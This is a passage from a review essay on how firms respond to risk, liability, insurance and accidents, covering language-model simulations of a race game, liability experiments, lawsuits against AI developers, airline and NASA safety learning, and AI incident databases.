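A researcher who used only one of these models to study people could have reached very different conclusions depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%, which would have suggested that people respond sharply to observed risk. Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices also fell as the risk rose, from 100% to 72% and then 54%.

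GPT-5.4-nano may be a poor substitute for human participants, even though its average was close to theirs and its choices varied little with the maximum risk. It seems to have reached that average in a different way. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. If the averages matched in this game only by coincidence, GPT-5.4-nano would be a poor basis for predicting what people do when the rules change. The human figure needs some caution because the statistical model predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

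People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. A clustering method sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the humans. GPT-5-nano followed three of them in 95% of its records. Its narrower range is probably partly due to the design, because the model always played against a copy of itself, while the humans played against strangers with different habits.

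A model can also give plausible answers without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In a separate test, the same model never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it in up to about a third of decisions when the same rules came with a different story. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test, so we don't know how well they understood the race.

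Some prompts included a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Across the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk preference was almost uncorrelated with Unsafe choices (−0.015). A simulation that gave models the risk preferences of real participants would therefore have produced a strong link between risk preference and Unsafe choices that is absent from the human data.

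## Studies of liability for harm that surfaces late

In the race games, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, but firms often harm other people. Liability is meant to restrain them. When the harm surfaces late, the firm also pays late, so liability works only if the prospect of paying years from now changes what the firm does today.

### Liability rules in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, compared three rules in an experiment where a firm could spend money to make an environmental disaster less likely. Strict liability and negligence were equally effective, and both did better than no liability.

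In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (2016), Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter looked more closely at what happens when the firm cannot pay in full. They ran four versions of a game with 160 students in Strasbourg, 40 per version. In each of ten rounds, a student had 80 units of play money (worth 8 euros) and could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of it on prevention. An accident wiped out another player's 90 units. Under unlimited liability, the student had to replace all 90, if necessary from a separate fund of 100. Under limited liability, the student paid only what was left of the 80. Every student made these choices as the injurer and learned only after the last round whether they would be paid as injurer or victim.

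The table gives the average payoffs implied by the accident formula in the paper, leaving out the separate fund.

| Spent on prevention | Chance of accident | Injurer, unlimited liability | Injurer, limited liability | Both players together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 1.9 | 10.6 | 91.9 |
| 20 | 59% | 7.2 | 24.8 | 97.2 |
| 40 | 38% | 5.9 | 24.8 | 95.9 |
| 60 | 22% | 0.2 | 15.6 | 90.2 |
| 80 | 9% | −8.4 | 0.0 | 81.6 |

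Students who knew these odds spent an average of 23.4 units on prevention under unlimited liability and 33.0 under limited liability. Limited liability can increase this spending, even though it is supposed to make firms careless, because an injurer who would lose everything in an accident loses nothing extra by having spent some of it on prevention. After an accident, the victim bears the cost of that spending because less money remains for compensation.

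The two players' combined payoff is highest when the injurer spends 20 on care, so students under limited liability spent too much on average. Spending 40 instead of 20 also lowers the victim's average payoff from 72.4 to 71.0, because the drop in compensation outweighs the benefit of fewer accidents.

Lampach and colleagues predicted that selfish players would spend 20 under unlimited liability and 40 under limited liability. A student who cared only about money had some reason to follow the first prediction but practically none to follow the second, because under limited liability spending 20 earns 24.81 on average and spending 40 earns 24.84. The experiment is good evidence that limited liability does not always reduce care, but it gives only weak support to the theory's account of how people calculate.

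It also matters whether a precaution reduces the size of a harm or its probability. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2021) reports a two-firm experiment in which safety spending reduced the size of the harm, and firms that could not pay their full share spent too little. That fits the theory of the judgment-proof firm, which gains nothing from reducing a harm if its share would still be more than it can pay. In Strasbourg, spending reduced the probability of an accident, which does help such a firm.

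### When the odds are unknown

In the other two versions of the Strasbourg game, students did not know which of five sets of odds applied. If they spent nothing on prevention, the chance of an accident could be anywhere from 77% to 97%. The experimenters told them that the middle set, which matched the odds in the table, was the most likely.

Lampach and colleagues predicted that uncertainty would raise average spending under both unlimited and limited liability. Spending rose from 23.4 to 28.9 under unlimited liability but fell from 33.0 to 28.5 under limited liability. The fall was significant at the 5% level in one of their two tests. The direction of the effect under limited liability was unclear in their theory, so their prediction there was more of a guess than a consequence of the model. They also expected optimists to spend more, but found no reliable sign of this after controlling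 for other characteristics.

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, another experiment on liability losses, found that people without insurance took more precaution when they knew the probability of a loss than when they didn't. The Strasbourg result under unlimited liability was the opposite. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an unfamiliar hazard will make a firm either more or less careful.

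Students in Strasbourg also spent more after an accident. They were 2.3 percentage points less likely to spend nothing in the next round and more likely to spend 40 or above. Across the five spending options, this amounts to about 1.6 units of extra spending, compared with about 8.3 for the switch from unlimited to limited liability when the odds were known. Students who knew the odds learned nothing new about the risk from an accident, so their reaction was a fairly pure response to the damage itself. The effect may be somewhat larger than this estimate, because students who habitually spent little had more accidents and presumably went on spending little.

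### Motives other than the bill

Liability may change behaviour partly because people learn from it what they owe to others. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) let participants choose between actions that could benefit them at a stranger's expense. The experiment compared strict liability and negligence with no law, and some participants faced enforcement too weak to deter anyone who cared only about money. Liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour, and the results suggest that strict liability did so more than negligence.

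Where the injurer's payment goes also affects how much care people take. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports experiments in which an accident cost the injurer the same amount whether it was paid as a fine or as damages to the victim. A purely selfish person would take equal care in both cases. But people took less care under fines when the revenue went to a prosocial purpose, perhaps because an accident seems less bad when some good comes of it.

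If these motives carry over to companies, liability could restrain a firm even when victims seldom win their cases. They may not, because a manager shares the decision with many others and may have left the firm by the time anyone is hurt. A student in a laboratory experiment decides alone and learns at once whether the decision harmed a stranger. In the Strasbourg experiment, the accident came in the same round as the decision.

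### Firms with years to prepare

Delay gives a firm time to reorganize before any claim arrives. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found small firms entering hazardous sectors where harm takes a long time to appear. One explanation is that larger companies leave dangerous work to small ones, which have little to lose in court. But small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons, such as a general shift towards outsourcing. Entry is evidence of a wish to escape liability only to the extent that it exceeds entry into otherwise similar industries without the hazard.

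Liability that comes years after the harm can fail to deter even a company with enough money to pay it. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed the decision by DuPont, a large American chemical company, to keep emitting C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. They concluded that polluting looked profitable given what the company could expect to pay.

Suppose a company faces a one-in-five chance of a $1 billion bill in 25 years, and it discounts future payments at 10% a year. The expected payment is $200 million, but it is worth only about $18 million today. If cleaner production costs $30 million now, the company saves money by polluting, even if it can afford the whole billion and has judged the hazard correctly. A regulator that only made sure firms could pay for the harm they cause would not change this company's decision.

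### Lawsuits that drove suppliers away

Liability can also lead firms to abandon useful products. In *Punishing Robots* (2019), Galasso and Luo set out a simple model of a firm deciding how hard to work on a new technology. The firm's effort equals

(b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>) + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H

where b is the profit from the new (N) or old (O) technology, r is the probability that it injures someone, and H is what an injury is expected to cost the firm in litigation. H stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, because a lawsuit takes up employees' time and damages the firm's reputation.

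Suppose the new technology would earn 0.3 more than the old one but is 10 percentage points more likely to injure someone. If H is 1, effort is 0.2. If H rises to 3, effort falls to zero. If the new technology were instead 10 points safer, the same rise in H would increase effort from 0.4 to 0.6. Heavier liability should therefore push firms towards safer technologies, and it discourages innovation only when the new technology is riskier than the old one.

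Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore of large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984, which found that firms with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. This correlation may arise because firms that make complicated products both face more lawsuits and do more research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo studied American states that capped the damages patients could claim from doctors for non-economic harm, such as pain. A cap was associated with a 15% fall in patents for medical devices. The fall was largest in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim, probably because doctors who faced less liability had less use for devices that reduce risk. The number of highest-quality patents did not seem to fall.

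Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved its products, and surgeons regarded them as safe. Widespread problems appeared only in the late 1980s, and in 1990 the company filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material for the implants and, unlike Vitek, had plenty of money.

DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers of materials for permanent implants withdrew from the market.

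Withdrawing was reasonable for each supplier. If supplying a material brings in $5,000, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $40 million legal fight costs $40,000 on average, eight times the revenue. But the suppliers' withdrawal did nothing to correct whatever had gone wrong at Vitek, and it threatened the supply of safe implants as well as dangerous ones. If this was an over-reaction, it came more from the legal system as a whole than from any one firm.

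Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies whose suppliers did not face the new threat of liability. They left out the technologies involved in the lawsuits. Patents in the two groups had risen in parallel before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell substantially relative to the others, and the gap widened over the next five years. Device makers seem to have cut back mainly because they expected to run short of materials.

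The parallel trends make it fairly likely that the lawsuits caused the fall. The effect of Vitek alone is harder to determine, because a leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt in this period and patients sued its suppliers too. Congress acted only in 1998, when it exempted material suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implant.

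The suppliers are an exception to the idea that firms wait until they suffer damage themselves. Many left after seeing what happened to another company. But what they had seen was the risk of being sued, which in this case did not match the risk of hurting patients. DuPont itself kept emitting C8 when liability seemed remote, yet it paid heavily for having sold a small amount of material to a company that failed.

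### How insurance changes care

Insurance can replace a possible payment many years away with a premium due now. Whether this makes a firm more careful depends on what the insurer can observe about the firm.

Take again the firm with assets of 400 and a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If we ignore delay, it refuses a precaution that costs 6 and halves the chance of harm, because this would cut its expected liability by only 4. Now suppose the firm is fully insured. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution and charges a premium of 20 regardless, the precaution saves the firm nothing, so insurance weakens an already weak incentive. If the insurer can check and cuts the premium to 10, the firm saves 10 and takes the precaution.

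This firm would never buy the policy. Even with the discount, the premium and the precaution together cost 16, while the firm expects to lose only 8 if it has neither. So the firms that society would benefit most from having insurers discipline are among the least likely to buy insurance. Some people may instead buy too much insurance. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, participants were more likely to buy insurance after ambiguous increases in the probability of a loss. The study suggests that this could explain why people tend to over-insure against liability when they could take more care.

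*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care because the insurer pays for the loss, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counter this by leaving the firm to pay part of each loss, setting premiums firm by firm, monitoring, or refusing cover to firms that ignore its safety standards. Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect if these measures reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it.

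Insurers have often failed at this. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to win market share, and even encouraging clients to hide information or treat safety as a box-ticking exercise. Insurers have also succeeded, for example by auditing firms, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. The dispute is over how common each outcome is, which examples alone can't settle.

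Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the firm's customers. Customers who fear a dangerous product can stop buying it, so firms already face some of the pressure an insurer would apply to prevent ordinary product accidents. Bystanders can't exert that pressure because they aren't buying the product. Managers are also especially likely to misjudge rare disasters, as the experiments on rare losses suggest.

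Trout recommends a narrow compulsory insurance scheme for developers of the most advanced AI systems. A single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer it owns to insure itself, because the loss would then stay with the developer.

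Delayed harm makes the scheme harder to run because the insurer also gets its claims data late. It would have to set premiums from tests and inspections, long before it knew whether those premiums were right. Pooling helps a little. If each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, a developer with monthly releases would cause such a harm about once every eight years. An insurer covering five similar developers would see a case about every 20 months, which is still slow for an industry whose products change several times a year.

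Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so may have an interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the article. The larger weakness is that the article bases its case for AI insurance on theory and analogies with other hazards, such as nuclear power, and does not measure whether an insured AI developer takes more care.

### AI developers in court

AI developers now face the first sizeable group of lawsuits over injuries linked to their models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists several.

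| Case | Court | Stage listed |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Florida | Order on motions to dismiss, 2025 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | State court, California | Complaint, August 2025 |
| Montoya v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Colorado | Complaint, September 2025 |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | State court, California | Complaint, November 2025 |

Character Technologies runs a service where people talk to chatbot characters. An order on a motion to dismiss decides only whether a claim can go forward, not whether the company caused the harm, and a complaint gives only one side's account. OpenAI also faces a suit from the California attorney general over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit seeks changes to OpenAI's testing.

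State and federal legislators have also started to write liability rules for AI developers, mostly to address alleged harms such as chatbot-induced suicides. A death that follows a long period of chatbot use would be a delayed harm that is particularly hard for a court to judge, because the victim may have had other troubles and the model may have changed many times during that period.

When a developer changes a product after a lawsuit, it is hard to tell whether the suit caused the change. The death behind the suit also leads to press coverage, anxious customers and new bills in the legislature, any of which might have been enough to prompt the change. To isolate the effect of the suit, a researcher would need something like the comparison in the implant study, with similar products of which only some faced legal action. That comparison isn't possible with a handful of lawsuits against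 a few companies that all watch one another.

Lawmakers also have to decide who should pay when a business uses an AI system and somebody else gets hurt. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products. A separate AI Liability Directive would have presumed that operators of AI systems were at fault for a broad range of damages, but the EU withdrew it.

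*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models the choice between holding the user liable and holding the developer liable. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which users cannot observe. A user, such as a doctor or an engineer, then decides whether to rely on the system and whether to spend money checking its answer. If the user is liable, he has the right incentives to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user has less reason to check.

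In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the user liable is worthwhile only when it leads the user to check and checking is badly needed. As the technology becomes more accurate, the case for making the developer liable instead grows stronger. At intermediate levels of accuracy, an improvement in the technology can make things worse because users stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues assume that harm can be traced to the decision that caused it. When harm surfaces slowly, the user may never learn that the answer was wrong, and perhaps neither party will expect to pay damages.

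Ramakrishnan raises the more basic problem that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. If a developer runs a test, finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer can use the result in court. If it never runs the test, the lawyer has less evidence. The threat of paying for actual harm would then leave fewer known risks that anyone could act on.

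Courts could answer this by treating a failure to test as negligent in itself. That works for well-known dangers, where a judge can ask what a careful developer would have done, but it works badly for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of yet. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, and would let some victims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves in a way that resembles a crime. But he concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make developers look for risks before release. He is predicting how developers will respond to incentives, and the same lawsuits could also push a nervous developer to test more. So far there is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

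## Studies of firms after accidents

Plane crashes and train wrecks become public the same day, while a lawsuit may reach a firm years after the harm. Transport industries also have accident records going back decades, so researchers can check whether firms become safer after an accident. Most of these studies treat a firm as having "learned" if its later accident rate is lower. But accident rates can fall even when a firm has changed nothing.

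### Airlines

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, when the airlines had a total of 1,346 accidents and incidents. An aviation accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. For each airline and year, the researchers compared the number of events per 100,000 departures with the airline's events over the previous three years, counting the previous year's events in full, those of the year before at two thirds and the oldest at one third.

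The number of past events made little difference. One extra event in the previous year was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

The variety of causes seemed to matter much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and scored their variety as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. A single cause scores zero, and four causes from four different categories score 1.39. Airlines had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures when the variety of causes within each event was one standard deviation higher. They had 1.66 fewer, about 40% of the average rate, when the variety across all their recent events was one standard deviation higher.

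An executive at one airline said the company had learned more from two very different accidents than it would have from either alone. Within a year, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The airline later saw that the accidents were related, because both the pilot and the crew had been trying to save time in a company that prized on-time departures. If only the first accident had happened, the airline might have blamed the pilot and investigated no further.

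Airlines with more varied experience later had fewer pilot errors, but past errors of one type did not reduce later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. *Driven to Distraction*, a later study of learning from failure, argues that failures blamed on human error take up much of an organisation's limited attention.

The result on variety calls for some caution. Airlines with more events usually have a wider range of causes, and the number of recent events had a correlation of 0.82 with the variety across them. Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the number of events, but it is hard to separate the effects of two measures that are so closely correlated. A long list of causes may also come from a more thorough official investigation, which would help the airline whatever the causes were.

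In Haunschild and Sullivan's main results on airlines, each extra point of accident severity on a four-point scale went with about 2.2 more events per 100,000 departures. Only airlines with more uniform fleets had fewer events after severe ones. One might expect the opposite overall result if damage itself made airlines careful, and Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* cites research on airlines among its evidence that the worst accidents bring the largest improvements. Less safe airlines may have both more accidents and worse ones, so Haunschild and Sullivan's overall result doesn't necessarily mean that severe accidents made airlines careless.

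### Learning from other firms' accidents

Airlines that flew a mix of aircraft types tended to be larger, and they seemed to improve as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, which also rises as technology improves and regulators tighten the rules, so the result is weak evidence that these airlines were learning from other companies' accidents.

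A firm can miss a lesson from another company even when both operate the same type of machine. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own operating and accident experience, and more from that of other railroads, than when the rate was close to that level. Dahlin and Baum suggest that a firm near its target makes small changes to what it already does, while a firm far from it searches more widely. If they are right, a railroad near its target may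 learn little from another railroad's wreck.

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared failures with successes in orbital rocket launches between 1957 and 2004. It found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that this knowledge faded more slowly.

One likely reason is that people investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew members, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Successful launches rarely get such scrutiny, even when they succeed only by luck.

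### How accident rates can fall without learning

A firm's accidents tend to fall after a bad year by chance alone, even if its risk stays the same. For example, a firm with a constant risk of one accident a year on average will have three or more in about 8% of years. The year after, it will again have one on average, which is a drop of at least two thirds.

Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether a chance return to the average could explain their finding on repeated errors. They argue that it would have affected all accidents, whereas they found a fall only for accidents with a single cause. This defence is reasonable, but it does not cover the other findings.

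For example, one version of the analysis compared each mixed-fleet airline only with its own average. Each extra event in the previous year was associated with about one fewer event per 100,000 departures. These airlines averaged 2.8 events per 100,000 departures, so three extra events in one year would have been enough to eliminate events the next year, which is not believable.

The method probably accounts for part of that estimate. Suppose an airline with a constant risk has six accidents in six years. If three happen in one year, the other five years average 0.6 accidents. If a year has none, the other five average 1.2. Comparing years within this airline's record will therefore make it seem that years with many accidents make other years safer, even though the risk never changed.

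The launch study has a related but more serious problem, because it relates the result of each launch to running totals of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this approach on 1,000 computer-generated records in which the chance of failure was always 1%, so there was no learning to detect. The method still found statistically significant signs of learning in most of them.

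We can see why by dividing a record into stretches that each end with a failure. Within every stretch, the failure comes after the largest number of successes, so the regression estimates that successes make failure more likely. But the failure rate over the whole record is flat, so to fit both facts, the regression must also estimate that each failure lowers the risk again.

The same article then applied the method to real liver transplants. Each earlier death within a day of surgery seemed to lower the next patient's risk of dying that soon by about 0.17 percentage points. In random data built to resemble the transplant records, the apparent reduction was 0.35 points, so the hospitals' apparent learning was smaller than chance alone would produce.

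With a method that avoids the problem, the risk was slightly *higher* just after a death. About 1.1% of patients died within a day of surgery, and the figure rose by about 0.7 percentage points if the hospital's previous patient had. Deaths earlier in the previous ten operations made no clear difference. This is good evidence against rapid learning. But hospitals performed a transplant about every nine days, so ten operations cover only about three months, and new training or equipment could take longer to have an effect.

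*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* does not claim to refute the earlier studies, which differ in their details. Its criticism applies less to the airline study than to the launch study, because the airline study counts only events from the previous three years, and a fixed window like this is close to what the article recommends. Madsen and Desai's comparison of failure with success needs to be repeated with a better method before anyone relies on it.

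Unsafe firms may also disappear, which makes the survivors look as if they have learned. If two airlines of equal size have rates of 2 and 8 events per 100,000 departures and the second one closes, the average falls from 5 to 2 although neither has improved. *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), a press release on the launch study, says that older airlines have fewer accidents and more experience of failure, but they are also the airlines that have stayed in business.

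Even when a firm changes, a regulator may have required it to. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum identify four ways railroads learn from accidents. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, copy how other railroads responded to theirs, or adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that has investigated a particular accident. Regulators may also intervene after an agency finds a pattern across the whole system, in which case the improvement may only reflect compliance.

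Haunschild and Sullivan raise the same possibility for airlines with mixed fleets, which may face more pressure from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Their results on variety did not change when they accounted for differences between years, so new rules that affected every airline equally cannot explain them. An order to a single airline might, as might an insurer's demand for changes after an accident. Passengers benefit whether an airline responds on its own initiative or under pressure, but a response that depends on a strong regulator may not occur in an industry without one.

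### Drug makers that swing back

The airline and launch studies measure results, so they reveal little about what firms did. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, looks at companies' activities. It develops a theory from two space shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tests it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. A serious error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a new boxed warning on a drug's label, or a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve.

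After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a shift from innovation to safety. The effect on safety weakened over time, and companies returned to other priorities, which led to later errors.

The return to earlier behavior may be less worrying than it sounds, because a company that has investigated a side effect and found the answer has no reason to keep running trials on it. The initial change may also have causes other than caution. A company whose drug the FDA has rejected may need more trials to get it approved, and one that has withdrawn a profitable drug may have less money for inventing new ones. The evidence that companies change their behavior after serious errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become more careful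 and then forget.

Still, there are good reasons to expect firms to become less careful over time. The people who remember the error leave, new executives arrive with other plans, and investors want growth. Outside pressure also eases as the media and the public lose interest, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time* names complacency as the most common cause, with a long period without serious errors creating a false sense of security.

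A successful safety programme can produce that complacency. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious error each year, and a new programme cuts this to 2%. The chance of five years without an error is then about 90%, but it would have been 59% even without the programme. After five such years, a manager could easily conclude that the programme was unnecessary. If the company then ended it, the annual risk would return to 10%.

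It is hard to say how quickly responses fade. Haunschild and Sullivan found that events from the previous three years, with older ones given less weight, predicted airline accidents better than the previous year alone or the full record. This suggests that an accident's influence mostly fades within about three years, although they report that the choice of window made little difference to their main results. At NASA, 17 years passed between the two shuttle disasters.

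Liu and Triantis built a simulation in which attention to safety jumps after an error and then steadily declines. In the simulation, firms that emphasised safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data and assumes that attention fades, so it cannot show that real firms behave this way. But it does identify a difficulty for any firm that learns mainly from damage, which is that it has fewer chances to learn as it becomes safer.

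### The Challenger launch decision

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by studying how organisations respond to warnings that come without harm. The best-known study of this kind is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found damage to one of the rings.

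The shuttle had returned safely, and it did so again on later flights with similar damage. Each time, engineers analysed the problem and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Damage that had begun as a departure from the design became something they expected. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, and the gradual change in what counted as normal made the decision to launch look reasonable. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

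The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. A booster joint failed soon after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Earlier flights had given a clearer warning than the people in that discussion recognised. They looked for a link between temperature and damage mainly among the flights with damage, where it was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the flights without damage, and found signs of heat damage on only three of the 20 flights with O-ring temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four of the colder flights.

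By 1985 NASA and Thiokol had engineers working on a better seal because of the damage, but the shuttle kept flying. Its 24 safe flights gave little reassurance, because even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

Vaughan studied a single case, chosen because it had ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often organisations come to accept a fault in this way. Haunschild and Sullivan give another example, the repeated problems with Boeing 737-200s pitching up, which received little attention. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that many disasters have followed warning signs that organisations ignored, and proposes a system for continuously learning from such signs.

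### Reports of near misses

Commercial aviation has gone further than most industries in collecting such warnings. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed high ground. The crew reported it through a new internal programme, and United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

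United acted before it had suffered any damage, which is fairly direct evidence that a report of a near miss can change what a firm does. Sharing such reports across the industry became routine only after the fatal TWA crash, which led to a national scheme. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, unlike the FAA, cannot punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

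It is harder to measure how much reporting reduces accidents. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents separately, each extra recent incident was associated with about 0.09 fewer incidents per 100,000 departures, roughly 5% of the average. The association was no longer statistically significant in the version of the analysis that measured variety across incidents. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Recorded incidents rose substantially after the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984, though flying had presumably not become more dangerous.

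The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) warns that commercial aviation will have fewer accidents and serious incidents to learn from, and wants airlines to study ordinary flights too. Studying ordinary flights would also show how crews usually deal with problems, which studying only failures cannot.

Reporting systems work only if firms pass on what they know, and a legal duty does not guarantee that they will. Drug manufacturers must tell the FDA about serious adverse events within 15 days of learning of them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, an analysis of more than 1.6 million reports found that the longer a report was overdue, the more often it involved a patient's death. Companies may have been reluctant to disclose the worst cases, but deaths may also take longer to investigate.

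### Executives who lived through disasters

Executives also bring their own experience of disaster to the job. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, studied American chief executives who grew up in places hit by hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters. They measured each executive's exposure by the number of disaster deaths in his or her birth county when the executive was between 5 and 15.

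Companies run by executives with moderate exposure took more financial risks, such as borrowing more, than those whose executives had seen no fatal disasters. Executives with extreme exposure were more cautious. Bernile and colleagues suggest that people who experience a disaster without seeing its worst consequences become less sensitive to risk. This resembles the near-miss experiments, where people who had escaped harm by luck were often more willing to take risks.

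The executives' own taste for risk cannot have determined their childhood exposure, because children do not choose where they are born. But a company that already wanted to take more risk may have hired a bold executive. Deaths in a county are also only a rough measure of what a particular child saw or understood.

The study also concerns financial decisions, such as borrowing, and an executive who borrows heavily may still be strict about product safety. A natural disaster in childhood differs from an industrial accident because the executive's decisions did not cause it. Someone who survives a hurricane may become more or less afraid of danger, but does not learn from it which company decision to change.

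## Records of AI incidents and what they miss

Executives can learn from an AI accident only if someone notices and reports it. When an AI system sends a false form to a government office, the only trace may be a few lines in an unread log.

### How incident databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems. Its editors work from media reports, note who developed and deployed each system, and group the cases by type. Their round-up for May to July 2026 lists 12 cases of AI-generated sexual abuse and intimate imagery, and 19 cases of damaged credibility in law, policy and journalism, such as court filings with fabricated citations.

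A harm usually enters the database only if the press covers it, so the count depends on how many harms the press covers as well as how many occur. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 similar harms every year, and the press covers 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. The count doubles from 100 to 200 although the number of harms has not changed. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the count for the latest year may be too low.

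The OECD runs a monitor that labels news articles about AI as incidents if harm occurred, or as hazards if it plausibly could. AI writes at least some of the reasoning behind these labels. One article labelled a hazard warned of AI-assisted attacks on banks but described no actual attack. A rise in recorded hazards may therefore mean only that people are talking more about AI risk.

Even when a harm is recorded, the record may not identify anyone who decides on deployment. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examined the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) dated between 2019 and July 2026. In 398 of them, the record named only individuals or generic actors, such as unknown scammers. In another 400, the researchers could not confidently match the named organisation to a company. Together, these are 57% of the incidents.

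### AI incidents in company filings

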